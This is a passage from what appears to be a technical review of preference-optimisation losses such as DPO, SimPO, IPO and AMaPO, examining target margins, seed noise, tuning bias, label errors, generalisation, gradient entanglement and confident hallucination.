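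This comparison doesn't show that SimPO's margin is harmful, because SimPO also drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The learning rate could matter too. Halving it restored most of Llama 3's mathematics score in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

IPO is a better test of how the margin works because it differs from DPO mainly in having an exact target. Its 2.6-point lead has a p-value of 0.06 even before the correction. In Meng and colleagues' chat experiments, IPO's length-controlled win rate was below DPO's on all four models. If both results are real, whether an exact target helps depends on the task.

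The lack of other significant differences is also only weak evidence that the losses perform equally well. Two losses that vary as much between seeds as DPO would have to differ by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The gains claimed for adaptive margins are usually 1 to 5 points, and this design would fail to detect most of them. The seeds may also not have varied the training much, because for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss.

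*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scores models on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role play. SmolLM-3B's average fell from 4.84 before preference training to 4.70 after DPO and 4.59 after SimPO. On Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO's average was 0.17 higher than DPO's. The differences between DPO and SimPO are too small to give a reason to prefer either loss.

A comparison that tunes everything equally takes a lot of compute. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO in one loss, including a margin γ, reduces the compute by adding one component at a time, searching only the setting that matters most for each addition, and leaving the learning rate fixed. This is reasonable, but it is risky for margins in particular, because a search at a single learning rate can make a margin look better or worse than it is. In Çağatan and Akgün's small-model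 experiments, margins that worked at a low learning rate failed at a higher one.

### Seeds and tuning

Most papers on adaptive margins report one training run per setting. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which proposes a rival method called GAPO, reports results for SimPO trained on Mistral Instruct with three new seeds and fixed settings. The average raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The difference between two single runs of the same method would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from three runs, but it is as large as many of the gains reported for adaptive margins.

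Published scores for SimPO vary by a similar amount. Its length-controlled win rate on Mistral Instruct ranges from 29.3% in Sun and colleagues' run to 32.1% in Meng and colleagues'. This range is wider than any gain over SimPO reported for this model in the AlphaDPO, γ-PO and AMaPO papers, which is a reason to compare methods only within one group's runs.

Some gains are clear despite the noise. GAPO's raw win rate over the same three seeds was 38.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its worst length-controlled result was better than SimPO's best. Researchers who propose an adaptive margin could settle much of the uncertainty by running the same kind of test.

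Tuning can also create an apparent gain. According to Gupta and colleagues, SimPO's developers chose its learning rate, β and γ by win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, which they also used to report results. The best score in such a search is partly luck. If every setting were equally good and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of four settings would be expected to score about 1.4 points above the true average, and the best of 12 about 2.3 points. Adding a coefficient with three possible values turns four settings into 12, so it raises the expected best score by about 0.8 points even if the coefficient does nothing.

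AlphaDPO adds a coefficient to tune, α, and γ-PO adds τ. An extra coefficient can give a method an advantage if it is tuned on the same prompts used to report results. Tuning on a separate set of prompts would remove most of this advantage.

### Labels and judges

The source of the labels can matter more than the choice of loss. When Wu and colleagues switched to training data labelled by a stronger reward model, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 rose by 11.7 points with DPO, 11.8 with SimPO and 12.1 with AlphaDPO. Switching from SimPO to AlphaDPO added about 3 points with either set of labels.

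Reward models also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, and these may affect adaptive margins differently from random errors. *Learning Where It Matters* tests DPO with both kinds. Between the lowest and highest rates of flipped labels, DPO's reward accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0% when the flips were random and to 52.0% when they depended on response length. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to resist noisy labels, fell from 66.2% to 58.8% with random flips and to 44.9% with length-dependent ones, which is worse than guessing.

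Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO only with randomly flipped labels. A systematic error could be more harmful, because the policy can learn it. If a reward model always prefers the longer answer, the policy will learn to separate those pairs widely, and γ-PO will give them larger margins. AMaPO would stop adding a margin once a pair's gap was above average, but until then it would train the policy strongly towards the wrong answers.

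The judge that grades the trained model may share the labeller's biases. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes its method's poor Arena-Hard score on Mistral Instruct (10.5, against 14.4 for DPO) to the benchmark's lack of a length correction. DPO's responses had an average length of 513, compared with 468 for the paper's method. This 9% difference may not explain the whole gap, but it shows why a method that shortens answers, as AMaPO does, can look better on one benchmark than on another.

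### New prompts and new responses

Deng and colleagues tested generalisation more directly by measuring how often each policy ranked UltraFeedback pairs correctly in four conditions: pairs like the training data, and pairs with new kinds of prompt, new kinds of response, or both. Each cell gives the accuracy of SimPO and then AMaPO, in per cent.

| Starting model | Like the training data | New prompts | New responses | Both new |
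|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 78.1, 77.3 | 91.1, 91.4 | 78.6, 77.9 | 76.3, 76.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 84.5, 84.0 | 95.7, 96.5 | 93.5, 94.2 | 93.2, 94.3 |
| Mistral base | 78.0, 79.3 | 91.1, 92.5 | 76.1, 83.6 | 75.9, 83.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | 81.4, 82.9 | 95.2, 94.9 | 86.3, 91.7 | 85.6, 90.9 |

AMaPO's advantage over SimPO is almost entirely on new responses with Mistral, where it scores 5 to 8 points higher. With Llama 3, the two methods are within about a point of each other in every condition. SimPO is slightly ahead on new responses with Llama 3 base and on new prompts with Mistral Instruct, although Deng and colleagues write that AMaPO achieves the best results in all the new conditions.

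The four conditions differ in difficulty, so it is hard to compare columns. Both methods are 11 to 14 points more accurate on pairs with new prompts than on pairs like the training data, so the pairs with new prompts must be easier. Deng and colleagues present SimPO's 15-point drop on Mistral base, from pairs with new prompts to pairs with both new prompts and new responses, as a failure to generalise. Compared with pairs like the training data, however, the drop is only 2 points. Comparing methods within a column is more reliable, and there AMaPO's gains on Mistral are large enough to take seriously, even though the paper gives no error bars or repeated seeds.

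DPO ranks the fewest pairs correctly in every condition but one. The test puts DPO at a disadvantage because it leaves out the reference model, which is part of the score DPO trains.

Better ranking of new responses didn't lead to a matching improvement in chat performance. AMaPO's largest gain in length-controlled win rate, 4.4 points, was on Llama 3 base, where its accuracy on new responses was slightly lower than SimPO's. On Mistral base, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and the win rate by 2.8.

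In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) evaluated generated answers instead of rankings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B in one domain, such as summaries of Reddit posts, and tested them in another, such as summaries of news articles. They compared DPO, ORPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and two reinforcement learning methods. None of these has a hand-set or adaptive target margin, so the study doesn't test whether margins affect generalisation.

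A study by Karouzos and colleagues gives an idea of how large the effect of the data can be. When they trained Llama only on Reddit summaries, its win rate against human-written news summaries was 38% with DPO, 51% with KTO and 35% with ORPO. They then had a larger model write summaries of the news articles and used these as the preferred responses. The win rates rose to 79%, 83% and 82%, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new summaries also reached 83%, but the outputs became less varied. The choice of loss mattered much less with suitable data, so changing the margin alone seems unlikely to help much.

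### When both responses become less likely

The gap can widen while both responses become less likely, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean better text. Deng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues, who call the underlying problem gradient entanglement. The model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of both responses, so an update meant to change one probability also changes the other.

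The effect follows from the gradient of the loss. Write a for the gradient of log π(y_w) and b for the gradient of log π(y_l). A small step of plain gradient descent on one DPO pair moves the parameters in the direction a − b. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

- preferred response: k · (|a|² − a·b)
- other response: k · (a·b − |b|²)

where k is the learning rate multiplied by β and by the gradient weight. The gap widens by k · |a − b|², which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever a·b is greater than |a|².

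For example, let a and b be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the other response, and suppose the update is k(a − b) with k = 0.1. If a has length 1, b has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then a·b = 1.6. The log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.06 and that of the other by 0.24. The gap widens by 0.18, so the loss improves although both responses have become less likely. This happens most easily when the two responses are similar, because their gradients then point in similar directions.

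A target margin affects these formulas only through the gradient weight in k. Changing the margin for a single pair therefore makes both movements larger or smaller but can't reverse either. (SimPO's averaging changes the lengths of a and b, but the same argument holds.) In the example, a larger margin would lower the preferred response's probability sooner. Across a batch, an adaptive margin can still help or hurt, depending on whether it shifts weight towards pairs where the problem is mild or severe, but none of the rules described earlier uses the angle between the gradients.

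In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured where probability moves during training. They trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's HH dataset for five or six epochs. The table shows the changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model they started with.

| Loss | Change in the gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
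| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO made preferred responses about 150,000 times less likely, on geometric average, while greatly widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Gate-DPO, the paper's own method, reduces the influence of a rejected response once its tokens become improbable. It reached the same gap as IPO, so the gap alone would not distinguish the two models, but it made preferred responses more likely, whereas IPO made them less likely, and it lowered the probability of unrelated responses far less than IPO did.

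A lower probability for the preferred response isn't always harmful. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that the outcome depends on which responses gain the lost probability. If they are as good as the preferred response, the shift is harmless, and a moderate fall may even make outputs more varied. Mouiche and Bahi's model is also small, and they trained it for five or six epochs, while SimPO usually uses one.

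The size of the implicit gap can also vary widely with the random seed. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), four DPO runs on Qwen3-8B that differed only in their seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps. IPO's gaps were between 4.9 and 7.1, close to its target of 5. If the DPO figures are log-probability differences, as IPO's are, even the smallest corresponds to Δ = 15 at β = 0.1. A target margin of 1 would make almost no difference to a pair whose gap is already that large. The experiment didn't measure text quality, so it shows that IPO controls the gap but not that IPO's answers are better.

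### Ranking accuracy against win rate

The same distinction affects ranking accuracy, which Deng and colleagues treat as the main factor in a method's success. Their results for AlphaDPO are hard to reconcile with that view. The table shows AlphaDPO's scores minus SimPO's, in percentage points, with RM-Bench accuracy averaged over its three difficulty levels.

| Starting model | RM-Bench accuracy | Length-controlled win rate |
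|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | +1.9 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3 base | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Instruct | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | −0.7 | +1.9 |

AlphaDPO improved ranking most on the model where its answers worsened most, and on another model its ranking worsened while its answers improved. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and AMaPO improved on SimPO in both measures for every model. But the AlphaDPO results show that better ranking isn't a reliable sign of better answers. Larger values of γ in SimPO also affected ranking and answer quality differently, as did Chittepu and colleagues' choice between their two ways of sampling comparisons.

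One reason is that ranking tests measure how the policy ranks responses it is given, whereas a win rate depends on the responses it writes. A policy can learn that one supplied answer is better than another and still put too much probability on a third answer that is worse than both.

### Margins and confident wrong answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, connect widening gaps to a failure that chat benchmarks may miss. They call a wrong answer to a factual question a "confident hallucination" if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. These errors are dangerous because checking the model's confidence won't catch them. On 22,267 questions, five chat models each produced 10 to 35 times as many confident hallucinations as the base models they came from. The comparison covers all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning,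 so by itself it is only weak evidence about margins.

Huang and colleagues differentiate the SimPO loss and note that it keeps increasing the preferred response's lead until the lead reaches γ/β in log-probability per token. From this derivation, they conclude that the loss drives the model towards near-certainty whether or not it has learned the facts.

The derivation doesn't show that the margin is why training keeps pushing the two responses' rewards apart. The logistic loss has no cut-off even when γ is zero, so a positive γ only strengthens the push. The derivation also doesn't establish how the gap between two complete training responses affects the model's confidence in the first word of an answer to a different question.

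To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 preference pairs. "Token lead" below is the difference between the model's raw scores for its two most likely first tokens. Huang and colleagues call this a logit margin, but it is not a target margin or an implicit gap. The last column follows from the accuracy and the number of confident errors.

| Model | Token lead | Accuracy (%) | Confident errors | Confident errors as a share of all errors (%) |
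|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.61 | 47.8 | 1,615 | 13.9 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 3.80 | 45.4 | 1,687 | 13.9 |
| DPO | 3.92 | 47.1 | 1,641 | 13.9 |
| DPO with a capped gap | 3.70 | 47.7 | 1,580 | 13.6 |

SimPO's clearest effect here was a 2.4-point loss in accuracy. It made 72 more confident errors than the starting model, but it also made more errors of every kind, and the share that were confident didn't change. SimPO's token lead was smaller than DPO's even though it made more confident errors, the reverse of what the proposed mechanism predicts. Its first-token probabilities were also more spread out than the starting model's.

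No run used SimPO with γ = 0, so the experiment doesn't show that the margin caused even that loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to SimPO's lack of a reference model. This explanation fits poorly with their proof for DPO, which assumes that the reference model provides no restraint on facts it hasn't learned. These measurements therefore don't directly support the claim that SimPO's margin causes confident hallucination.

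The evidence is better for limiting the implicit gap during long training. The capped version of DPO replaces Δ in the loss with the smaller of Δ and a ceiling, so a pair stops affecting training once its gap passes the ceiling. Over ten epochs, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first to 42.9%, while the capped version's stayed at 47.6%. Ordinary DPO's confident errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 at the eighth epoch, when the capped version made 1,559.

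But after one epoch, the cap prevented only 39 confident errors out of 1,630. DPO's confident errors also fell to 2,137 by the tenth epoch while its token lead kept growing, so the lead isn't the only influence on them. On Qwen3-8B, the token lead didn't grow out of control under DPO, and the cap made little difference. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* found very large implicit gaps in the same model. The training conditions differed, but this is another reason not to treat the token lead and the implicit gap as interchangeable.

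The ceiling is adaptive, which allows a rare comparison with a fixed one. For each prompt, it equals

M₀ · e^(−κH/log V),

where H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and κ is a coefficient that the developer sets. Higher entropy means more uncertainty and a lower ceiling. With M₀ = 3.8, κ = 1 and a vocabulary of about 33,000, an entropy of 0.9 lowers the ceiling only to about 3.5, so it is nearly constant for ordinary amounts of uncertainty.

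A pilot on 2,000 questions fits this. Ordinary DPO made 153 confident errors, DPO with a fixed ceiling made 142, and nine versions with adaptive ceilings made between 138 and 143 each. The fixed ceiling accounts for most or all of the improvement, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also looked for side effects. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the capped version left it unchanged. On GSM8K, the capped version scored 51.6% and ordinary DPO scored 49.5%. These results suggest that limiting the gap can protect other abilities, which is separate from improving chat answers.

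### Safety and larger models

There is little direct evidence on safety. ODPO reduced toxicity in a 2.7-billion-parameter model, but most of its advantage over DPO disappeared with more data. AMaPO ranked safety responses in RM-Bench more accurately than SimPO did. None of the results so far measures whether a chat model trained with an adaptive margin refuses harmful requests or admits when it doesn't know an answer, so it is an open question whether the choice of margin makes such a model safer or more honest.

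If both responses in a preference pair refuse a harmful request in slightly different words, training can make both less likely, and some of the lost probability may go to answers that comply. These pairs are near ties with similar wording, so their gradients are likely to be entangled. MADPO gives extra weight to near ties, and AMaPO does so while their gaps are below average. A safety test for either method should include such pairs and examine the answers the model writes.

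Such a test could follow the design of Karouzos and colleagues, who trained models on safety preferences about cybercrime and then measured the share of safe responses to prompts about violence and physical harm. With KTO, 35.5% of Llama's responses were safe after training only on cybercrime, and 95.5% were safe after training on responses that a larger model wrote for the new domain. Repeating the experiment using SimPO with γ = 0, with a tuned constant γ and with an adaptive margin would show whether margins affect how safety training transfers.

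The evidence is also limited to models of up to 9 billion parameters for AlphaDPO and γ-PO, and up to 8 billion for AMaPO and DPO-PoP. These results may not hold for much larger models, since *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that the ranking of training algorithms can reverse as models grow.
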